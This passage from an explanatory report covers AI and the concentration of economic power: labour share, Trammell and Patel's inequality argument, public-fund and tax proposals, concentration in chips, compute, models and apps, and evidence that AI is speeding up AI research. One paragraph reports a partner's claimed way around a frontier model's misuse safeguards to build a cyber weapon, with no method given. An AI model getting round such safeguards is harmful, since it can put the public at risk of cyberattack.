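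The Economist calls the ranking only a best estimate, because early data are poor and the scores for control are subjective. The ranking also compares the peaks of finished careers with the careers so far of people whose technology is still young. Employment seems a doubtful measure of power for AI in particular. Ford needed tens of thousands of workers, who could strike or leave. A company that did the same work with software would score lower in the ranking, even though its owner would depend on fewer people.

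### What happens if machines can replace workers in general

Past technologies replaced people in some tasks but made them more useful in others, so people who owned no machines eventually received much of the gain through higher wages. If AI and robots could do nearly all work more cheaply than people can, people would no longer share in the gain through wages, and their income would depend mainly on what they owned.

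Suppose the richest tenth of a population earns 30 per cent of all wages and owns 70 per cent of all capital. If the labour share is 60 per cent, the richest tenth receives 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46 per cent of national income. If the labour share falls to 20 per cent, it receives 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 62 per cent, even though it still owns the same 70 per cent of capital.

| Labour share | Income share of the richest tenth | Income share of everyone else | Growth in total income needed for everyone else to break even |
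|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 54% | none |
| 20% | 62% | 38% | 42% |
| 0% | 70% | 30% | 80% |

The last column matters because AI could also make the economy much larger. If total income doubled while the labour share fell to 20 per cent, the poorer nine-tenths would be better off on average. People who own nothing would do much worse than that average. At that share, total income would have to triple to keep total wages unchanged.

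Whether more capital lowers the labour share depends on how easily it can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model,

capital income / labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and c is a constant. Suppose capital receives 40 per cent of income, and the amount of capital per worker then quadruples. If σ is 0.5, the extra machines are of little use without more people to run them, and capital's share falls to 14 per cent. If σ is 2, the machines remain useful, and capital's share rises to 57 per cent.

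### Capital in the 22nd Century

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

Trammell and Patel say that, in the past, production needed both people and machines. A third hammer, for example, is not much use to someone with two hands. When the rich accumulated capital, returns on capital fell and wages rose, which limited the growth of inequality. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital could not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Full automation would remove this limit on inequality, because adding robots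 could then keep raising output without any more workers.

They use the Gini coefficient to suggest how unequal incomes might become. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computer chips. The income figure could therefore go well above 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

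Differences in saving and returns would then widen the gap. If two groups each own half of all capital, and one group's capital grows by 5 per cent a year and the other's by 8, the second group will own 80 per cent after 50 years. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies before the public can. The share of American corporate capital in private companies rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent recently.

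They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. Poor countries have grown quickly by combining foreign machines with underused workers, and this would no longer work if machines didn't need workers. Natural resources could make up for little of this loss, since they bring in only about 5 per cent of world income.

Trammell and Patel make no claim about when full automation will arrive. Their critics mostly doubt that the rest of society would change so little once it did. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, collects many of the objections in *Dos Capital*. He accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks several of the premises are unlikely: that people would remain in control of AI systems far more capable than they are, that AI systems could not accumulate property of their own, and that governments would keep respecting existing property rights without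 limit. The technology analyst Ben Thompson likewise finds it odd to imagine such powerful AI still obeying the property laws of 2025.

People also disagree about whether the inequality would matter. Mowshowitz would gladly accept a long life with a thousand times his present wealth, even if other people owned galaxies. The economist Tom Holden thinks what people consume matters more than what they own, so he would tax consumption rather than wealth. But as Mowshowitz acknowledges, great wealth can buy political power, which would affect even people who were comfortable.

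The argument about the labour share is much stronger than the forecasts about later centuries. It assumes only that machines replace labour widely enough that wages stop growing with output, and that governments leave most capital with its present owners for a few decades. It doesn't depend on complete automation or on claims about galaxies.

### Might people's work stay valuable?

Some economists expect the labour share to hold up because new work will keep appearing. Kishtainy cites Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who distinguish displacement, in which machines take over tasks, from reinstatement, in which technology creates tasks that people do better. Displacement has been stronger in recent decades because companies have mostly used computers to automate existing work. Kishtainy reports that some scholars want developers to aim instead for tools that increase the need for people,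 such as software that lets teachers and nurses give more individual attention.

Much of the economy is also physical. A machine that took over all work would have to cut hair and soothe crying toddlers as well as write reports. Nordhaus looked for signs that computers were about to replace labour throughout the economy and found that most of the conditions for this were far from being met. But he first published those tests in 2015, so they provide little evidence about how quickly recent AI could change that.

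Even very capable AI could raise the labour share if some important services still required people. Suppose AI made software, films and legal advice almost free, but people still wanted human carers. They would spend less on what AI produced and more on care, and carers' wages would rise. Trammell and Patel accept that this could happen but question whether it would last.

Thompson points out in *AI and the Human Condition* that people found new kinds of valuable work after machines replaced most farm labour, but he admits that his optimism may be wishful thinking. Farm workers could move to factories and offices because tractors couldn't do those jobs, but a sufficiently general AI might learn the new jobs as quickly as people did. Some human work would probably survive because customers want a person to do it. There would have to be a great deal of this work to support most of the population,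 and wages in every other job could not stay above the cost of a machine that did the same thing.

### Proposals to spread the gains

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) makes the mildest proposal, which is that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Suppose a company promises 20 per cent of its profits above 1 per cent of world output, and world output is 120 trillion dollars. If the company made a profit of 3 trillion dollars in a year, it would owe 360 billion, or about 44 dollars for each person in the world.

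A company loses little by making this promise while such profits seem unlikely, so it may be easier to get one now than later. But the clause would pay out only if a company became extraordinarily rich, and that company might then be powerful enough to ignore it. The rulers Acemoglu and Robinson describe faced the same problem, because they could not trust promises from people about to gain power. A company could also reduce what it owed by spending its profits on expansion.

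Public ownership would give people a share of the gains without relying on later generosity. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). According to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026), the bill covers "systemically important" companies, from AI developers to chip-makers, and aims to send every American a yearly payment. It had no official cosponsors when Munis (2026) wrote about it that month, but the general idea has wider support. OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves proposed public funds with stakes in AI, as Sanders points out in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*.

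The payments might be small at first. The Nation (2026) expects a fund to bring in only tens of billions of dollars at current valuations. An income of $50 billion a year would be about $150 per American. The magazine supports the fund mainly because shares come with votes and sometimes board seats, which would give the public some control as well as income.

Opponents include free-market groups and campaigners against monopoly. The Cato Institute (2026) considers the tax a confiscation of property and thinks government should remain a neutral regulator. The American Action Forum warns that a government with shares in the leading companies would tend to protect them from competitors. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, called public stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable" in *The Corner Newsletter* (November 2026). The US government already owns stakes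 in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026).

The objection about competition is serious. A public fund's shares would be worth more if companies kept their profits high, which would give the government a financial reason to tolerate monopoly. The consumers in Nordhaus's study gained because companies couldn't keep their profits high. The fund would be most useful if AI profits were going to stay high anyway, because rivals could not catch up or because capital had replaced most labour.

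In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier question why the owners of AI companies are so open to a public fund. They prefer a different kind of public ownership, in which public institutions develop and run their own AI models under democratic control. That would spread control directly, and could also push down the prices that private companies charge, but only if the public models were good enough for people to use.

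In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) instead propose letting writers, researchers and other producers of information bargain as groups over the use of their work in AI. This could raise their incomes as long as developers still needed new human material, but it would do much less for lorry drivers or cleaners.

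Taxes on capital would reach gains throughout the economy, including those of companies that merely use AI. In the earlier illustration, the richest tenth's income share rose to 62 per cent when the labour share fell to 20. A tax of one third on all capital income, paid out equally to everyone, would bring it back to 46 per cent. This figure excludes any effect of the tax on saving and investment. Trammell and Patel think that effect would be larger than it is today, because an automated economy would grow mainly by accumulating capital. They especially favour heavy taxes on large inheritances, since people seem to care less about the money they leave behind than the money they can spend themselves.

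Governments would find it harder to stop investors from moving their money abroad. When returns are 5 per cent a year, an investor who puts all new investment into a low-tax country needs around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax one. Trammell and Patel calculate that with returns of 100 per cent it would take no more than a year. Robot factories would also be easier to relocate than today's factories, because they would not need skilled workers nearby. A government could tax land without causing it to leave the country, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the roughly 5 per cent of income that those resources generate.

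Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate their taxes, though they expect this to become harder as the rewards for attracting capital increase. Voters would also have to keep enough influence to demand such taxes after employers no longer needed their work. Even a successful tax in the United States would not help people in countries that own little AI capital unless Americans chose to share the revenue with them.

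## How concentrated is AI today?

A few American companies already own most of the world's AI capital. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that five of them owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But AI depends on a chain of suppliers, and some stages are much more concentrated than others. Toolmakers equip the chip factories, which usually make chips designed by other companies. Data-centre owners install the chips and rent many of them to developers, who train AI models. Other companies build applications on those models.

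### Chips and the machines that make them

Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the patterns on the most advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. ASML needed almost two decades to get from a prototype to commercial chips, so tacit skill probably protects its lead more than secrecy does.

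Chip fabrication is almost as concentrated. Stead and Hobbs put the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at around 90 per cent. A 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association found that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's most advanced capacity in 2019. TSMC's share and Taiwan's are no longer the same, because TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona. Competition among chip designers does little to reduce the dependence on TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, the largest designer, as well as for Google, Amazon and AMD, so a customer who switches between them still relies on TSMC.

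Nvidia's share of chip design depends on whether one measures sales or computing capacity. Stead and Hobbs say that it made 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts its share of computing capacity at a little over 60 per cent. If both figures were for the same chips, Nvidia would be earning about three times as much as its competitors for each unit of capacity. They cover different periods, so this is only a rough indication of how much it can charge.

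Nvidia also depends on a few large customers. Four or five have provided about half of its data-centre revenue, Epoch AI notes, and they have the money to design their own chips. Google has gone furthest in doing so. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and its own chips supply around three quarters of that.

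### Who owns the data centres

Epoch AI's data show that it takes five companies to reach over two thirds of AI computing capacity. Stead and Hobbs say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control that much. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, had given the same share for three companies a few months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). The figure for three may come from the general cloud market, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have somewhat over 60 per cent of sales.

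Epoch AI measures capacity in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It compares how many simple operations each chip can do per second, so a chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3 units. Companies had bought about 20 million units by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest American owners allow a calculation of the Herfindahl index:

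| Owner | Capacity (million H100 equivalents) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon own 55 per cent of computing capacity between them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all owners' percentage shares, is about 1,240 if thousands of small owners hold the remaining capacity, and about 1,380 if companies about as large as Oracle hold it. Either way, ownership is about as concentrated as it would be with seven or eight equal owners, which US competition authorities would call moderately concentrated. Chip design and advanced fabrication are far more concentrated. Nvidia's 83 per cent of chip design sales alone contributes 6,889 points to that market's index, and TSMC's 90 per cent of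 advanced fabrication contributes 8,100 to its own.

The index is low partly because it treats the five companies as independent. They compete, but they are all subject to the same government. Their combined share also rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, while total capacity roughly tripled every year.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity rather than owning the chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the capacity in operation at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for older businesses, for example to choose which advertisements people see. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies one of its main rivals in AI models.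 It could in principle hinder Anthropic by renting it fewer chips, but it would lose a very large customer, and Anthropic could turn to Amazon.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models and keep the weights private. But open-weight models are only months behind. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a broad index of AI tests. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.

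That gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. By 3 December it had reached 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap shows no steady trend across earlier models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The true gap may be larger, because developers can have better models they haven't released.

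The browser maker Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, finds a somewhat longer average gap of 4.4 months in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can complete about half the time. For closed models this length has doubled every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the best closed model can handle tasks

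2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open one can. If the closed model manages 12 hours of work, the open one manages about 7.

Whether this difference matters depends on the work. Kimi K3 came first in a blind comparison of website code, but in professional office work it was 92 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. That gap means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time. This is a real advantage, but many customers would give it up for a much lower price.

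Customers do seem to be switching. In August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market, though, because it attracts customers who like to switch and misses everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the change is recent, and that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work, whereas the newest open-weight models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

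American companies have adopted Chinese models too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on this, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The companies depend less on their supplier than customers of a closed model do, since Moonshot can't take back weights they have already downloaded. They still depend on it, or on another developer, for the next version.

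Open weights widen access to models much more than they widen the ability to make one. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. Running a very large model also takes expensive hardware. On the index that Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on a single server scores about ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, but the open models were 12 percentage points less likely to make it into a finished product. Developers complained most often about the cost of computing. Even a free model can therefore bring business to the companies that own data centres.

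### Cheaper capability

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of using AI at a fixed level of ability, measured by test scores, falls about 13-fold each year. Some costs have fallen much faster than that average. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less.

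Mozilla's figures show a slower fall. The list price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. List prices can fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score, because a newer model may need fewer words or attempts to reach the same answer. Prices can also rise, as they did in August 2026, when DeepSeek more than doubled what it charged for its models' output.

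Falling costs mostly give more organizations access to abilities that the leading developers already had. A hospital can soon afford AI that only a bank could buy a year earlier, but neither can build the next frontier model. Building one still requires an enormous number of new chips, so the number of companies competing at the frontier may stay small even as more people use AI.

### Applications

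The market for applications looks the most open, because a small company can build a product on someone else's model. *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) warns that such companies depend on whoever controls the infrastructure they need. A model provider can also compete with the companies that use its model. For example, a coding tool that runs on Claude competes with Anthropic's own coding tool.

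Large companies have an advantage in consumer products because they already reach people in other ways. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since the middle of 2026. These assistants can shop, book travel or deal with a government office for their users. An agent that can already read someone's email and calendar is more useful than a rival's agent without that access. Colville counts 29 Google products that could be linked to its assistant or used to promote it, including Android, Chrome and Gmail, and 18 for Microsoft.

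Colville fears that one or two companies will end up deciding which shops and news sources people see, and will charge businesses to reach those people. This is a forecast, since six large firms are competing today. Whether it comes true depends a lot on how easily people can switch, and an agent that has spent years learning a user's habits may be hard to leave.

### Who decides who gets a model

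Market shares are a poor guide to who can withhold a model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but wasn't sure that the model was much better at finding them.

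Two months later the US government showed that it, too, could withhold a model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company by letter to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its more restricted version, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

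The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

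Governments had used export controls on AI chips before, but this was the first time one had used them to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). It is uncertain whether the law allows this. Customers receive Claude's answers while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether the company has exported anything. Rozenshtein points out that export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and that the House passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. Controlling the weights themselves would be easier to justify, but it would hardly affect customers and would mainly stop Anthropic's foreign employees from working on the model.

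The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day. No court had to decide whether the order was legal.

The episode probably gave the government more influence over other developers. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose identities the government knew. OpenAI released it more widely after Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved the wider release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this is in effect a licensing system. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework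 and said that nothing in the order authorised mandatory licensing.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but kept it secret. In October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing a model with allied governments, according to the think tank report *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The report warns that a president could use such a system to give one political party early access to a new model, or to hold back a company whose rival the president's family had invested in. It doesn't allege that either has happened, but secret rules would make such favouritism hard to detect.

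Three developers compete at the frontier, but one government can now delay any of them, so control over access to the best American models is more centralised than the market for them. The government doesn't have the same power over open-weight models. The Commerce Department could forbid American firms to use Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it couldn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

### Regulators and a chip company's purchase

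Competition authorities are examining some of the concentrated layers of the AI industry. The US Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses basic processor designs to many companies and has begun to compete with them in data-centre chips (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). The Department of Justice is asking about Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for 12.93 billion dollars.

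Hugging Face matters because it hosts open-weight models, which are the main source of competition for the leading developers. If Nvidia made the site work best with its own chips and software, customers who used open-weight models to avoid depending on a dominant developer would become more dependent on Nvidia, the dominant chip company. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other chip-makers. European regulators are studying that promise, and ten civil society groups have asked them to open a formal investigation.

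Merger rules based on turnover can miss a deal of this size. The European Union normally reviews a purchase only if at least two of the companies each have a turnover there of more than 250 million euros, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about 150 million dollars a year. Nvidia is challenging the EU's decision to review its purchase of Run:ai, another company below the threshold, and the European Court of Justice is due to rule later in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, regulators may find it harder to stop large firms from buying important companies while they are still small.

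### What a crash would do

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, expects a collapse in AI investment to strengthen the largest companies unless regulators act first, because these companies could absorb their failing rivals. American railways are the precedent. Companies with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt in the depression that began in 1893. Bankers then combined many of them into the few large groups that dominated the railways by the early 1900s.

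Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, prefers to compare AI with the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s. Investors lost huge sums, and later owners bought the cables cheaply. Nandlall thinks utilities and infrastructure funds could buy AI's assets in the same way, which would bring new owners into the market.

If an AI company went bankrupt, different kinds of buyers could take over its assets. An infrastructure fund could easily run a building with a good power connection, but it would have less use for a research team or a half-trained model, which Google or Microsoft could use immediately. Google and Microsoft also have large incomes from other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on selling AI. A crash would therefore be more likely to reduce the number of frontier developers than the number of data-centre owners.

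### Four possible markets

Where the profits and power end up may depend on two questions, according to Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*: how interchangeable AI models become, and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. The answers give four scenarios:

| | Little capital needed | A great deal of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | Generic AI: models are like medicines after their patents expire, and application companies gain | Brent Crude AI: models are like oil, which is the same from every seller but takes a giant company to produce |
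| **Models stay different** | Specialized Frontiers: companies with rare data lead in their own fields | Big AI: a few developers stay ahead and earn high profits |

Gahntz argues that only one of four scenarios, Big AI, would justify the very high valuations of the frontier developers. Chip companies and owners of computing capacity do well in all four, since every model needs hardware. Some policies would therefore be useful in any scenario, such as making it easier for customers to switch cloud companies.

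Today's market has features of both scenarios on the right-hand side. Building a frontier model takes a lot of capital, and for many ordinary tasks an open-weight model a few months behind is a good substitute. Profits from those tasks should shrink as customers switch, as in Brent Crude AI. But the leading developers can still charge more for work that only the newest models can do. If AI speeds up AI research, a three-month lead could become much more valuable.

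The chip layers are concentrated on any of these accounts. ASML has no commercial rival for its most advanced machines, and TSMC has only weak rivals. Nvidia's position is less secure because its largest customers are designing their own chips. A small group of competing companies owns the data centres, and newcomers can enter if they raise enough money. Models are the most competitive layer for everyday use, but only three companies lead at the frontier. Applications are open to new companies for now, although the companies behind phones, browsers and email services have a head start with consumers.

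## Could one AI developer or country pull far ahead?

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the strongest models that companies keep private. This lead is a modest advantage while progress is steady, but it could become a large one if AI systems took over improving AI.

### How a lead in months becomes a gap in capability

The argument begins with AI systems doing researchers' tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, which lets a developer do more research without hiring more people. That research produces better algorithms, which make AI systems more capable on the same chips, so each new system can do more and better research than the last. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion if the cycle keeps accelerating through better algorithms and data, without more chips.

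Even without an intelligence explosion, the size of a lead depends on how fast the technology improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third of the previous year's level. Together, these gains increased "effective training compute" more than tenfold a year. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, brought the total to more than 30-fold a year.

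If capability grows by a factor of g each year, a lead of L years puts the leader ahead by a factor of g^L.

| Growth in capability per year | Gap from a three-month lead | Gap from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100-fold | 3.2 times | 10 times |

If progress doubles in speed, tenfold growth every year becomes tenfold growth every six months, or a hundredfold a year. The gap to a follower that stays six months behind then widens from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 10. The follower does even worse if only the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and grows a hundredfold over the next year, while the follower grows tenfold. The leader finishes at 32 times the follower's level, and the follower would need another 18 months at its own pace to reach that level.

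It is hard to say what these multiples mean in practice. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could barely write coherently, and by 2023 GPT-4 could answer questions fluently. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective compute grew about ten-million-fold between the two, or seven tenfold steps. A gap of one step would be a clear advantage, but probably not enough by itself to dominate everyone else. A gap of 1.7 is only about a quarter of a step.

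### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

Each improvement in software may be harder to find than the last, so the cycle could also slow down. The outcome depends on the returns to research, usually written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty, and the next doubling comes sooner. In a standard model,

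growth rate of efficiency = c × A^(1 − 1/r),

where A is efficiency and c is a constant. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho (2024), in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, estimated about 1.4 for computer vision but about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, drew on this work and used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. They guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into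 less than one, but only about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. These percentages are best read as informed guesses because the range for r is so wide.

The main objection is that, even with enough researchers, training a new model from scratch takes months and testing an idea often takes a lot of computing power. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reply that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so these steps could speed up too. But developers may prefer to use these efficiency gains to run larger experiments, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one.

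In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four developers to study whether researchers can substitute for computing power. In one version of their model they could, so extra AI researchers would speed up progress even with the same chips. In a second version, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, adding more of either helped little without more of the other. The data can't yet show which version is right.

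The work people still do can also be a bottleneck. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that a huge speed-up in coding need not mean a huge speed-up in research. If researchers spend half their time on code and AI makes that half eight times faster, their work as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times faster.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The best outside evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

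Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

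Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The difference is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals.

Readers can't check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters most for whether a lead could grow, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards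 Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic withheld the analysis behind it.

Anthropic's explanation was that the information could speed up other developers. If so, rivals could partly catch up just by learning what Anthropic knows.

The result surprised some experts. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

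OpenAI reported similar changes in its own research. In October 2026, its agents completed 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the rise.

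The coding agents' performance varied widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Staff complained about the agents' research judgement. They said that the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

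Progress doesn't speed up in direct proportion to the number of tasks completed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warned that the overall pace of research would probably not rise as fast as the company's measures of agent use, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

### How soon could AI research run itself?

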